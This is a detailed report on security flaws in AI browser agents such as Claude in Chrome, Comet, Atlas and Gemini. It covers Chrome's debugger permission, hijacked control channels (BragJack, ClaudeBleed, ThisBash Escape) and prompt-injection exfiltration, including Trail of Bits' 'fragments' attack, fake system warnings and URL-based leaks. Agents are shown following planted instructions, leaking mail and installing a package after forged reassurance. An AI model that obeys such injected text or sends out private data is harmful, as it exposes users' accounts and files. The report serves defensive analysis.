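In July 2018, Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, reported that extensions could use CDP to change where Chrome saves downloads. His report, republished as Packet Storm's *Chrome*, showed an extension saving a new file in a folder that controls remote logins. Horn understood Chrome's security model as confining extensions to the browser profile, the user's data inside Chrome, so this went beyond what a user agrees to when installing an extension. Chrome also copies extensions to the user's other devices, so one installation could have affected several computers.

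Google stopped extensions from using the download command this way in Chrome 71, according to Debian's *CVE-2018-18344*. Horn thought CDP's developers had assumed that untrusted code would never use it. He had suggested a broader fix, in which Chrome would require a special startup option and show a warning before allowing any extension with the debugger permission to run. Chrome still asks only for the permission.

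Moreno and colleagues reviewed Chromium's code more systematically and described six attacks. All six worked in every major Chromium browser the team tested, including Edge and Brave. The team reported the flaws to Chromium's developers between November 2021 and March 2022. The table lists each flaw's status when the paper appeared in 2023.

| What a malicious extension could do | Response by 2023 |
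|---|---|
| List open tabs and running extensions, including tabs in private (incognito) windows | Fix in Chromium 102 |
| Run code in ordinary tabs, including private ones it had no permission to enter | Fix for private tabs in Chromium 102; access to other tabs is the permission's purpose |
| Rewrite or click through Chrome's full-page security warnings | Fix in Chromium 103 |
| Run code in Chrome's settings pages, with access to saved payment cards | No fix yet |
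| Run code inside other extensions, such as password managers | No fix yet |
| Attach to the browser target and control almost any tab or extension | No fix yet; developers reclassified one of the flaws as "not-a-security-bug" |

The three unfixed attacks depended largely on exceptions that Chromium's developers had made for two of Google's own extensions, a screen reader and a tool for measuring performance. Chromium recognised these extensions by their ID alone, and an attacker could give the same ID to another extension. The Chrome Web Store would not accept the copycat extension, so the attacker would have to load it on the victim's computer another way.

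An earlier revision of Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* puts extensions that someone loads by hand or through malware outside Chromium's threat model, because an attacker who can do that already has access to the machine. Moreno and colleagues disagree, pointing out that criminals have used this method and that users in China, where the Chrome Web Store is unavailable, routinely install extensions this way.

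Chromium's position is easier to defend for agents that users get from the store or with the browser, since these have genuine IDs and gain nothing from the exceptions. It helps less when the target is a user's password manager. The current FAQ still says the permission should not allow control of Chrome's settings, but this doesn't establish that Chromium's developers removed the exceptions.

The security researcher ndevtk describes two more ways around the limits, and Google paid $3,000 for each report. In one, an extension that also had permission to save pages could read a local file by loading it in a frame inside an ordinary page. Cronin's 2018 change had stopped extensions from debugging local files directly. ndevtk links to a fix for this flaw.

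The other flaw let an extension with the debugger permission read cookies from sites that a company's administrator had set as off-limits to extensions. Google's payment suggests that it accepted this as a security problem, but ndevtk gives no fix, so an administrator shouldn't rely on that setting alone to protect logins from an extension with debugger access.

Chromium's FAQ now describes the debugger permission more cautiously. The earlier revision described it as the power to automate any website. The current one adds that the permission may in some cases bypass other restrictions, such as limits on sites or file access, and gives this as the reason for the broad warning at installation. This is hard to reconcile with Google's payments for reports of such cases. An extension developer can't tell from the FAQ which gaps Google will close and which it accepts.

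### Is the permission too large for an agent?

An agent that needs to scroll a map gets a permission that also covers login cookies, network traffic and code in every tab. Moreno and colleagues call this excessive because Chromium's own security checklist advises developers to split such powers into separate permissions.

The debugger permission has limits. An extension attaches to one tab at a time and cannot use about half of CDP's domains, and Chrome shows a banner whenever the extension is attached. Apart from the flaws above, the excluded domains and Chrome's extra checks protect the computer and the browser's settings. They do much less to protect the user's accounts on websites, where a misled agent can do most of its damage.

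Attaching tab by tab isn't much of a restriction either, because the user doesn't choose which tabs the extension attaches to, and the cookie commands that Moreno and colleagues tested reached beyond the attached tab. The banner helps expose hidden spying, but a user running an agent expects to see it throughout the task, and it looks the same whether the extension is scrolling a page or copying cookies.

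A better defence of giving agents debugger access is that many would have broad access anyway, through permission to run scripts on every site. For an extension with that permission, debugger access mainly adds trusted input, interactions that Chrome reserves for the user, and ways around some remaining limits. These additions matter, but are smaller than one might expect from the full list of debugger protocol domains.

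Moreno and colleagues also assumed a different attacker, a malicious extension that can send any command Chrome accepts. In indirect prompt injection, the extension is not malicious. The attacker misleads the model and can use only the tools that the extension gives it. None of the 21 tools in sshh12's list sends arbitrary CDP commands. A planted instruction could make Claude click or type, and could try to make it run JavaScript in a page, but it could not directly request every cookie in the browser. The wider permission matters if the extension itself has a flaw or if someone other than the model can send the extension commands.

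While discussing the reports from Moreno and colleagues, Chromium's developers considered restricting the debugger permission to users who had turned on developer mode, but dropped the idea because it would have affected legitimate developers. The researchers proposed requiring a separate permission for each CDP domain and replacing the banner with a dialog that asks the user to approve each attachment.

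Separate permissions would help an agent that needs only trusted input, since it could do without Network, Storage and Runtime. But some domains combine several powers. Page contains the screenshot command, and it also contained the download setting in Horn's report and the navigation command in ndevtk's file attack. Chrome would have to divide Page further to let an agent take screenshots without giving it these other powers.

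Even a permission for a single command would not separate scrolling from clicking, because Input.dispatchMouseEvent does both. Chrome would have to check the type of each mouse event, allowing mouseWheel and refusing mousePressed. That would suit an agent that only reads pages, but an agent that books flights needs mousePressed, which could also let it click "Send" in a logged-in mail account.

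## Who else can use the agent's control channel?

An attacker who plants instructions in a web page depends on the model to follow them. The control channel carries commands from the model to the browser. If the software at the browser's end accepts commands from anyone who can reach it, an attacker can send commands directly, without relying on the model.

In both Comet and Claude in Chrome, a command can pass through several programs, and each program that receives it must check whether the sender is authorized to issue it.

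### A port without a password

An agent that runs as a separate program often starts Chrome with a remote debugging port. The agent connects to the port and gets a list of open tabs, each with an address to which it can send CDP commands. Chrome doesn't require a password or check which program is connecting. Browserless' *How to Use Chrome Remote Debugging and When to Go Further* warns that anything that can reach the port can inspect pages, run commands and interact with tabs, and advises developers never to open the port on a public network interface.

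Keeping the port local blocks connections from the internet, but not from other software on the same computer, such as a malicious package that a programmer installed by mistake. Since version 111, Chrome has also rejected WebSocket connections to the port that carry a web page's origin, unless the developer has allowed that origin. This check doesn't stop local programs, which don't have to send an origin.

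In 2024, Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, which makes it harder for other programs to decrypt Chrome's stored cookies. Some criminals then turned to remote debugging to get the cookies from Chrome itself. Harris (2025) wrote in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* that people had discussed this method since 2018, but that Google saw more attackers using it after the new encryption arrived.

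Google responded in Chrome 136 by restricting the browser's two startup switches for remote debugging. One opens a port, and the other opens a pipe, a direct connection to the program that started the browser. Chrome now ignores both switches for its default data directory, where it normally keeps the user's profiles. To use them, a developer has to specify another directory, which has a different encryption key. According to Google's release notes, the change applies on Windows, Linux and macOS. For automation, Harris recommends Chrome for Testing, a separate build that keeps the old behaviour.

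An agent's developer can therefore no longer open a debugging port on the profile that most people use every day. The new directory starts without the user's logins, but the port still has no password. If the user signs in to their bank there for the agent, any local program that reaches the port can use that login too. Harris and the release notes discuss only Google's Chrome, so other Chromium browsers may not have the same protection.

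Chrome 144 added a way for an agent to work in the browser a user already has open. The user first turns on remote debugging on one of Chrome's internal pages. An agent can then connect through Google's Chrome DevTools MCP server, a program that gives coding agents access to CDP. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools.) When the server asks to connect, Chrome shows a dialog and waits for the user to allow the connection. It also shows a banner during the session. The dialog is safer than an open port because a program can't connect without the user noticing. It is less reliable for identifying the program, since a malicious one could ask when the user expects a request from the agent.

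Other developers reach the user's ordinary profile through an extension relay. The user installs an extension with the debugger permission, and the extension passes CDP messages between Chrome and a program on the computer. The relay doesn't use the debugging switches, so the restriction in Chrome 136 doesn't affect it. Chrome warns the user at installation and then shows only the debugging banner, without asking about each program that connects. Any further check is up to the relay's developer. If the relay accepts commands from every local program, it exposes the ordinary profile to all of them, as an open debugging port could before Chrome 136.

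### Messages from the vendor's page

Other extensions and web pages can also send messages to an extension. The receiving extension can restrict this by listing the permitted pages and extensions in the externally_connectable field of its manifest, the file that declares what the extension needs. An AI company can list its own website there, and Chrome will check each page's origin before delivering its message.

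That origin check works against an ordinary hostile page, but not against another extension that can change Anthropic's page. If an extension puts code into claude.ai, the code can run as part of the page and send messages from Anthropic's origin. Chrome reports the origin correctly, but the origin doesn't show who wrote the code.

In May 2026, the browser security firm LayerX reported a flaw in Claude's extension that it called ClaudeBleed. According to CyberScoop, the flaw let any other extension, even one without special permissions, pass hidden instructions to Claude. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions* explains that a minimal extension could inject JavaScript into the claude.ai page and send messages along a path that Claude's extension trusted. The demonstrations involved Gmail messages, files in Google Drive and private source code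 on GitHub. Chrome normally requires an extension to declare the sites where its scripts run, so "without special permissions" probably means that LayerX's extension needed only access to claude.ai.

Anthropic released a patch on May 6, and LayerX bypassed it within three hours, according to *open sesame*, a newsletter post about agents in logged-in browsers. The quick bypass suggests that the patch closed one route but left the extension's trust in the page largely intact.

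Another attack on the product followed in July. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days, and argued that all four attacks exploited the same flaw.

### BragJack

In September 2026, the security firm Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks that applied the same idea to five products. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), the firm divides each product into a "brain", which runs on its vendor's servers, and a "body" inside the browser, which can see the screen and take actions. The body accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com in Chrome or perplexity.ai in Comet.

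The attacker needs an extension already running in the victim's browser with two common permissions. One lets it change web pages, as ad blockers do, and the other, declarativeNetRequest, lets it change the browser's network traffic. With these, the extension injects code into the trusted page, and that code sends commands to the assistant's browser component as if they came from the vendor. The extension doesn't need the debugger permission because the assistant carries out the commands with whatever access the vendor gave it.

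The results differed a good deal between products.

| Product | What the attacker's extension could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Read local files, use the camera and microphone, take screenshots, leak the browser profile | Fix in version 143.0.7499.192, early January 2026; $7,000 bounty |
| Comet | Control the agent, read local files, take screenshots, leak the browser profile and browsing history | $7,000 bounty |
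| Edge | Control the agent | Fix in version 150.0.4078.48, July 2, 2026; $5,000 bounty |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | $900 bounty |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | $600 bounty |

Chrome is the clearest case of an attacker bypassing the model. The extension could not control Gemini's agent, but it could switch on the camera and read files because the browser accepted those commands from the page. Training the model to refuse every planted instruction would not have prevented this. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has warned that a highly privileged assistant could let attackers command the core of the browser.

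Forever Security considered Comet the worst case because Perplexity had built the whole browser around an agent with broad powers. After taking over the agent, the extension could read any file on the computer.

Only the Chrome and Edge flaws have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, with severity scores of 8.8 and 4.2 out of 10. The evidence for the other three is Forever Security's own account, although the bounties suggest that the vendors took the reports seriously. The Hacker News writes that the extension could reach each assistant with a single click, but its table lists all five attacks as needing no clicks, so it is not quite clear what the victim had to do. The attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and The Hacker News reports no use of them by criminals.

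An attacker without an extension might still reach the channel by exploiting a bug in the browser. An agent's background process receives page content in messages from renderers, so an attacker who has taken over a renderer can forge those messages and insert their own prompts. This is harder than writing an extension, but Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run Chromium versions that are weeks or months behind on security patches. Attackers may be able to use bugs that Google has already fixed in Chrome.

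### From the browser to the desktop

The risk is greater when the control channel reaches programs outside the browser. A local tool server is a program on the user's computer that gives a model tools, such as ones for reading files or running commands, often through MCP. Browsers normally make it difficult for an extension to start programs. Native messaging, for example, requires a separately installed helper program.

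In November 2025, the security firm SquareX reported that an interface in Comet weakened this barrier. Comet's built-in extensions could use the interface to set up a local tool server and so run commands on the computer, and Perplexity's own web page could trigger the extension that did this. To demonstrate an attack, SquareX loaded a malicious extension that copied the identity of one of Comet's own. The malicious extension put a script into the perplexity.ai page, and the page then triggered Comet's agent extension, which started ransomware on the machine.

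Perplexity rejected the report as false. It said that a person would have to turn on developer mode and load the malicious extension by hand, and that Comet asks for the user's consent before it sets up a local server. SquareX disputed the claim about consent and later reported that Perplexity had disabled the interface in an update.

Perplexity had a point about SquareX's demonstration, since a user who can be talked into loading a malicious extension by hand can probably also be talked into running a malicious program. But SquareX was mainly objecting to the interface, and its copied extension was only one way to reach the trusted page. BragJack later reached that page with two common permissions and without copying Comet's extension. The Hacker News' table lists reading files in Comet but not starting programs, so BragJack doesn't confirm SquareX's whole claim, but it undercuts the idea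 that only users who load a copy of Comet's extension are at risk.

Anthropic's Claude Dispatch let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. Gal Weizman, the Forever Security researcher behind BragJack, later found in *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026) that Dispatch could also be reached from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai. An extension that could control that site could therefore give Claude Desktop instructions in the user's name.

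His demonstration used four prewritten prompts. When Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package, the extension sent a reassuring follow-up that appeared to come from the user, and Claude went ahead. The extension also clicked the "Allow" buttons on the web page. The package opened the computer's calculator, a standard, harmless way to show that an attacker can run code.

In this case the model resisted at first, but not for long. An attacker who plants text in a web page usually gets one attempt and can't answer the model's questions. Weizman's extension could read Claude's replies and respond to them, and Claude treated those responses as the user's. Training a model to distrust web content doesn't address this, because the instructions arrive through the channel meant for the user.

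A malicious extension on one computer could run commands on another computer signed in to the same Claude account. If an employee used their personal account on a work laptop, an extension on their home computer could run code on the laptop, where the company's source code and cloud credentials were stored.

Weizman reported the flaw on May 14, 2026, and Anthropic acknowledged it as valid. Anthropic aimed to retire Dispatch by the end of October. Weizman argues that retiring Dispatch doesn't solve the problem because Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions also let the web direct an agent on the user's machine. He says extensions can attack them in the same way, but he demonstrated the attack on Dispatch and left a fuller treatment of the other two for a later article. His company sells security products for this market, but Anthropic's acknowledgement supports his central finding.

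An attacker can also tamper with the data sent back to the model. Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) examined the bridge that connects Claude Desktop to its tools, assuming that the attacker had already compromised the computer. The attacker could show the agent browser tabs that didn't exist and replace real tool results with false ones as the agent worked. A user might ask for an account balance and get the attacker's number, even though the model had chosen the right tool and the bank's page was genuine. The security firm SpecterOps also worked on agents on compromised machines in 2026.

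### Has such an attacker already won?

A sceptic could dismiss most of these attacks because malware on the user's computer can often steal passwords without an agent, and an extension that can change every web page can already read the user's mail and send messages from their account. Chromium's developers have used similar reasoning to exclude some attacks by manually loaded extensions from their threat model.

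The objection is strongest for malware that already controls the computer. Preamble's attacker could steal credentials before interacting with Claude, so the agent mainly added a new way to deceive the user rather than more access. Google still tried to limit local malware when it restricted the debugging switches. Harris described the aim as constraining attackers further and making their attacks harder, a modest goal that is compatible with some malware getting through.

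The objection is much weaker for extensions. Chrome limits an extension to the sites the user has given it access to, but an agent can remove that limit. LayerX's extension needed to run on claude.ai but could reach Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub through Claude. A user who lets an extension change the look of claude.ai is unlikely to expect it to read their email. BragJack and ThisBash went further, since an extension normally cannot turn on the camera without the user's permission or run a command on another computer.

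The agent may also save the attacker work. Stealing a particular document with an ordinary extension usually requires code written for the site that holds it. An attacker who controls an agent can ask for the document in a sentence and let the model find it. The requests come from the user's real browser, with the user's cookies, and could well resemble the agent's normal activity.

An attacker could plausibly have an extension in the victim's browser. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) describes extensions that impersonated a legitimate AI product and stole people's chatbot conversations. People who install extensions like these are likely to also use AI agents.

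### Proving that a command came from the user

The simplest defence is to authenticate the connection. A program that starts its own browser can use a pipe instead of a port, so other programs have nothing to connect to. A relay can require a secret that it shares only with the agent's program. The secret stops software that merely finds an open port, but not malware that can read it from the agent's files. ToolJack also suggests that authentication has to work in both directions, so that the browser can reject false commands and the agent can reject false results.

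Checking the sender is harder when the sender is a web page. VPN Central recommends a strict externally_connectable list for Claude, which keeps out unrelated sites and extensions. But the list would not have stopped code running inside the trusted page, so VPN Central also warns that an agent shouldn't trust a command just because it comes from a familiar origin. It also recommends signed requests and single-use approval tokens, so that an attacker can't record an approval and use it again.

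Signatures help only if the attacker can't use the signing key. If code in the claude.ai page can sign a request, any code that an extension adds to that page may be able to sign one too. It would be safer to have the user give orders in a part of the browser where other extensions can't run scripts, such as an internal browser page, instead of on a web page. This would be less convenient for the vendor, which can update a website at any time but has to ship a new version of the browser or extension to change an interface built into it.

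A narrow list of commands limits the damage when these checks fail. BragJack used one method against all five products, and what the attacker gained depended largely on what each body could do. In Edge, the attacker gained control of the agent but not access to the user's files. If Chrome's body had lacked a command for reading files, the attacker could not have read them there either. Vendors can limit the commands without solving the harder problem of verifying who sends them, although a general-purpose agent needs many commands to be useful.

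For the most dangerous commands, the software needs evidence that the user asked for that specific action. Weizman argues that a logged-in web session is not enough, and his code clicked "Allow" automatically, so a confirmation button on the same page adds little protection. The page could refuse script-generated clicks, but an extension might then skip the button and send the approval directly. The confirmation has to appear somewhere the attacker's code can't reach, as Chrome's remote debugging dialog does, and it has to name the action, so that approval to read one file can't be used to install a program.

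A desktop agent could show that confirmation on the computer that will run the command, which would have exposed Weizman's attack to anyone sitting there. But people use remote features like Dispatch because they are away from that computer, so the vendor could instead send the request to an app on the user's phone, which a browser extension can't operate. This would interrupt the user whenever the agent needs to do something risky.

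## Is an agent that only reads pages safe?

An agent that can only read pages would be safer than one that can also click and type, but how much safer depends on how it gets the page and whether it can request another one afterwards. Brave's attack on Comet began with a request for a summary, but Comet also gave its model tools for clicking and typing. A prompt on the user's phone makes sense before an agent installs a program, but few people would put up with one each time the agent opened a page.

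### Four ways to get a page to the model

The most limited way for an agent to read a page is to fetch it without the user's cookies. The server can't link the request to the user, so a bank's site returns its public home page or a login form. The model receives only what a stranger could see, although the page may still contain planted instructions.

If the fetch includes the user's cookies, the same address may return the user's account page. The server also treats the request as the user's own, and some addresses trigger an action when opened. Trail of Bits built a page containing a login link like those that websites send by email. When the user asked for a summary, the agent opened the link, and that alone silently logged the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then have typed private information into it.

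An agent can also read the tab the user already has open. The browser has already loaded the page, so no website receives a new request. For that reason, Mozilla's source code for Smart Window, a reading assistant in Firefox, always allows this. But the open tab may be the user's inbox, and some agents also read text the user has typed into a form but not yet sent.

An agent with the broadest access can read everything in the browser, including other tabs and the frames embedded in a page. If a webmail page shows an advertisement in a frame, the same-origin policy stops the advertiser's script from reading the mail. An agent that reads both puts them in the same conversation, so text in the advertisement can influence what the model does with the mail.

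### How a request can carry data out

A web address can carry data as well as a location. The server receives the full address that the browser requests and commonly logs it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attack in which planted text gets the model to request an address on the attacker's server with private data added to it, such as the user's email address. The attacker then reads the data in the server's log. The attack works whatever page the server returns, and even if it returns none.

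The user may not notice, because software also requests addresses to load an image or show a preview of a link. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested automatic previews in an agent that ran entirely on the researchers' own equipment. The attack caused an unintended request about 89% of the time, while the assistant still gave a harmless-looking answer. Checks that examined only the answer missed the leak in 95% of the successful attacks. Splitting the private text across several requests can defeat a filter that inspects each request separately, but it also made the attack less reliable, reducing one measure of leakage by 73%. These rates come from a test system and may not apply to commercial browsers, but they are a good reason to monitor an agent's network traffic as well as its answers.

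A similar attack worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads sources and writes reports. The Record reported that the flaw, called ShadowLeak, was exploited with an email containing instructions in white text on a white background. The instructions told the agent to find the employee's full name and address in the inbox, then open a supposed employee directory on the attacker's server. Nakibly and Babo, who reported the flaw, said the attack left no evidence on the network that a business customer could see, presumably because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

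An agent that is allowed to open only well-known sites can still leak private text. OpenAI points out that many of these sites have links that redirect elsewhere, so a request can begin at a trusted address and end at an attacker's. Trail of Bits also found leaks that didn't need a redirect. In one, the agent tried to open a nonexistent subdomain of a permitted site, with the private text in the subdomain's name. Anyone able to watch the unencrypted lookup could read the text. In another, the agent put the text into a Google search alongside unusual words that the attacker could monitor through Google's tools for website owners.

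OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. It keeps an index of public addresses, which its crawler collects without access to users' conversations. If an address is already in the index, it probably doesn't contain a particular user's secret, and the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI uses the same mechanism for navigation and bookmarks in Atlas, and Google checks addresses that the model writes in Chrome.

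The index check still allows small leaks. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes how an attacker could assign an ordinary, already indexed page to each letter and digit. A misled model could spell out a short secret by opening those pages in order. The browser may not request a page again if it has a saved copy, and requests may arrive in the wrong order, so the method is slow and unreliable for a whole inbox but more realistic for a six-digit login code. The blog suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make repeated characters harder to send.

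### The "fragments" attack on Comet

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before its launch. The firm did the audit in April 2025 and published its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, in February 2026. The account describes four techniques for misleading the agent: false instructions for summarizing a page, fake security checks, fake system messages and fake messages from the user. The firm used them in five attacks. In each one, the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page, and the agent sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

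In the simplest "fragments" attack, the attacker made a page look incomplete and included instructions to fetch the supposedly missing text in three pieces from separate addresses, then combine them at a fourth. All four addresses were on the attacker's site, but the first redirected to Gmail. Because the user was logged in, Gmail returned the user's mail, which the agent treated as the first piece. After fetching the other two, the agent opened the fourth address with all three pieces included in the address itself, which sent the mail to the attacker.

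A filter scanning for instructions to open Gmail would have found none on the page, because the redirect came from the attacker's server. The attack also didn't need a click or a completed form, so removing an agent's ability to click and type would not prevent it. Trail of Bits doesn't specify which of Comet's tools opened the addresses, but a tool that only fetched pages would have been enough if it used the user's cookies and followed redirects.

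The other attacks differed mainly in their pretext. One presented the copying of Gmail messages as an abuse check, with a promise that the site would discard the data and a threat of a 24-hour lockout. Another sent the mail to a supposed validator, which reported with "98% confidence" that the content was safe. A third used two pages. The first contained a fake message from the user authorizing the agent to share personal information with the site, and the second relied on that permission to request the mail.

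The remaining attack added a threatening system warning to the fragments page. The testers accidentally misspelled several words in the warning, and the attack worked. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognized the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Someone who had tested only the corrected version would have struggled to predict that the misspelled one would succeed.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". But Brave's Reddit attack, which also reached the user's Gmail, still worked in July 2025, about three months after the audit. Perplexity may well have fixed the specific weaknesses that Trail of Bits found, but its agent could evidently still read untrusted pages, access logged-in mail and send data out.

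### How private data enters and leaves the conversation

In a separate January 2026 analysis of missing isolation in agentic browsers, Trail of Bits breaks such attacks into smaller parts. It identifies four kinds of violation, each a way for data to cross between the four trust zones described earlier.

INJECTION brings untrusted data into the conversation. CTX_IN, short for "context in", brings in sensitive data from the user's sites or browsing history and may pass it on to the company that runs the model. REV_CTX_IN does the reverse, using data from the conversation to change the user's logins or history. CTX_OUT puts data from the conversation into an outgoing request. The table applies these categories to the four kinds of reading.

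| Kind of reading | INJECTION | CTX_IN | REV_CTX_IN | CTX_OUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch without cookies | Yes | No, if the page is public | No, if kept apart from the user's history and logins | Yes, through the address |
| Fetch with cookies | Yes | Yes | Possible, as with the login link | Yes, through the address |
| Text of the open tab | Yes, if others wrote any of it | Yes, if the page is private | No | No |
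| All frames and tabs | Yes | Yes, from several origins | No | No |

The two kinds of reading that expose the most data make no requests, so they can't send anything out by themselves. An agent limited to open tabs could still be tricked into giving a false answer, but it couldn't send the user's mail to an attacker. Adding a fetch tool, even one without cookies, creates that danger, because the agent can then read a private message in an open tab and put it into the next URL it requests.

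A planted instruction can do harm without any outgoing request. Trail of Bits used a PDF and a page on GitHub to make agents claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The firm also got an agent to recommend a fictitious company that supposedly made AI training 100 times cheaper. The planted text gave the agent a harmless description to use if the user asked for a summary, so asking for one would not easily reveal the trick.

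In other tests, the firm extracted private data from places a user might not consider private. Search results can depend on the user's location, so the firm had an agent search for nearby restaurants, work out the city from the results and send it to the attacker. On Instagram, the attacker sent the user a direct message containing instructions. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent leaked contact names or parts of other messages. The same weakness can affect any site that shows content from other users, including Slack and Wikipedia.

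Trail of Bits suggests running an agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, history or stored data. This would have stopped the fragments attack, because Gmail would have returned a login page. It would also stop the agent from summarizing the user's mail. Logging in again inside the separate browser would restore some of the usefulness and some of the risk.

For the longer term, the firm proposes extending the same-origin policy to the conversation. The software would keep a list of the origins of every page and file the agent had loaded. If the list were empty, the agent could make any request. If it held one origin, the agent could contact only that origin. If it held two or more, the agent could make no requests, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model. An agent under this rule could not read fares on two airlines' sites and then look for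 a third. The rule also might not stop the Instagram attack, because an agent that could send Instagram messages could send the stolen data to the attacker without leaving the site.

### What seven browsers let their agents read

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers: Brave Leo, ChatGPT Atlas (with and without Agent Mode), Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Comet. They examined what each agent read, whether it could act on a page and what it remembered from earlier conversations.

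The researchers made a set of pages about a person named Alice, each naming different animals that she liked, and asked each agent which animals Alice liked. The main page mentioned cats and a page embedded in it mentioned horses, so an answer that included horses showed that the agent had read the embedded page. Other animals appeared in another tab, in hidden text, below the visible part of the page or only for a visitor with a particular cookie. If an agent succeeded once, the researchers recorded that it could do the task. If it failed, they tried at least three more times in new chats.

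| Agent | Reads frames from another origin | Reads tabs from another origin | Reads masked passwords | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks | Runs its own script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No | No |
| Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission | With permission | No |
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes | No |
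| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse | No | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | No | No |

All of the agents read the main page as the logged-in user saw it, although Atlas in Agent Mode did so only after the user chose its logged-in setting. A summary button in any of these products could therefore give the model private data. The agents differed in their access to frames and other tabs. Copilot seemed unable to detect frames but could read tabs from different origins without prompting the user. Comet read frames from other origins but could read other tabs only if they shared the current page's origin.

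Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password the user had typed, even though the screen showed only dots. A screenshot would not contain the password, so these agents must have read it from another source, probably the page's underlying structure. Someone who types a password and then asks for help with the form may not realize that the model can read the password.

The researchers tested whether agents would follow a page's instructions by asking each one to do whatever the page specified. A real attack would be harder to carry out, because the user makes no such request. Atlas in Agent Mode typed the requested text. Claude, Comet and Gemini refused, and one said it could not follow instructions "embedded in web content". The researchers did not try more sophisticated instructions, so the refusals don't show how well these agents would resist a determined attacker.

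The researchers then stole data through Atlas in Agent Mode. Their page contained a frame from a different origin and a simplified planted instruction. Atlas summarized the page and the frame together and typed the summary into a box on the page, which automatically submitted it to the researchers' server. The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame stealing text from the surrounding page. This version is more worrying because many ordinary pages include advertisements in frames, whereas sites with private data often refuse to appear in frames or don't show the user's logged-in version there.

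Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude and Comet also had the access needed for this attack, but they did not find an instruction that made it work on them. In a different attack they demonstrated, Claude followed instructions from a frame after the user gave permission, and ran a script that changed the surrounding page, which belonged to another origin. Claude asked for confirmation even though the researchers had turned on the setting that lets it act without asking.

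In the theft from Atlas, the agent read data across frames and then typed it to send it out, so this was not an attack on an agent that only reads. But typing was only one way to send the data out. If Atlas had only been able to read pages and request addresses, stopping the leak would have depended on checking those addresses.

### Could not, or would not?

A "no" in the table may mean that the browser never gave the agent the data or the tool, or that the model had access but declined to use it. The tests often could not distinguish these explanations. The difference matters because no planted instruction can make Copilot repeat the contents of a frame it never receives, but a better instruction may get them out of a model that has them and has only learned not to mention them.

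Copilot consistently answered as if the page had no frames, which suggests that Edge left them out of the text it sent. Atlas without Agent Mode did not read frames in the final tests, but in earlier experiments it sometimes included their content in summaries. Roesner and Kohlbrenner think the model's training or instructions may explain this inconsistency. If so, Atlas's failure to read frames gives less protection than Edge's.

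This difference also affects how to read the vendors' responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end attack with a working planted instruction. That is a reasonable objection to any estimate of how often the attack would succeed, but not to the finding that Atlas let one origin's text reach another whenever the model cooperated.

Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not responded when the paper appeared, but a later University of Washington account lists Perplexity among the companies that declined the report. Gifts from Microsoft helped fund the research, but the study shows no obvious favouritism. Although it rated Edge as one of the more restricted browsers, it also singled out Copilot as the only agent that freely read tabs from different origins.

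The researchers recommend in their paper that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On the project's website, they only advise caution, with a particular warning about Claude for Chrome because it can run scripts. The products have changed since the tests in early 2026, so the table is not a guide to the current versions.

### What Firefox gives up

Firefox AI Mode was the strictest browser in the study. It shows a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT in a sidebar, and the chatbot receives nothing from the page until the user clicks a button to summarize it. Firefox then adds a visible prompt to the chat, containing the page's title and text from the main page but not from its frames. According to Mozilla's *Access AI chatbots in Firefox*, users can also select a passage, which Firefox sends with a prompt and the page's title.

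In return, the chatbot can't compare open tabs, read an embedded document or help with a half-completed form. It also can't click a link to find missing information, so the user has to open each page and send it to the chatbot. This may be enough for someone who only wants a summary of a long article, but not for someone who wants an agent to book a flight.

The visible prompt also didn't make Firefox's summaries safe. In October 2025, the security firm ERNW found an attack that used the page's title. According to Insinuator's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, an attacker could give a page a long title that began normally and continued with instructions. The tab showed only the first few words, and the chat window showed only the end of the prompt unless the user scrolled up. Firefox put the title into a message sent in the user's name, so the chatbot could treat the instructions as the user's.

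ERNW demonstrated the attack with Microsoft's Copilot, which the user had connected to their email. The free version could see only details such as the sender and subject, but some companies put login codes in the subject line. Copilot found a code from a travel site and sent it to ERNW's server by requesting an address that contained the code. Firefox only copied text into a chat. The chatbot, which the study's tests of Firefox did not cover, provided the email access and the ability to make requests.

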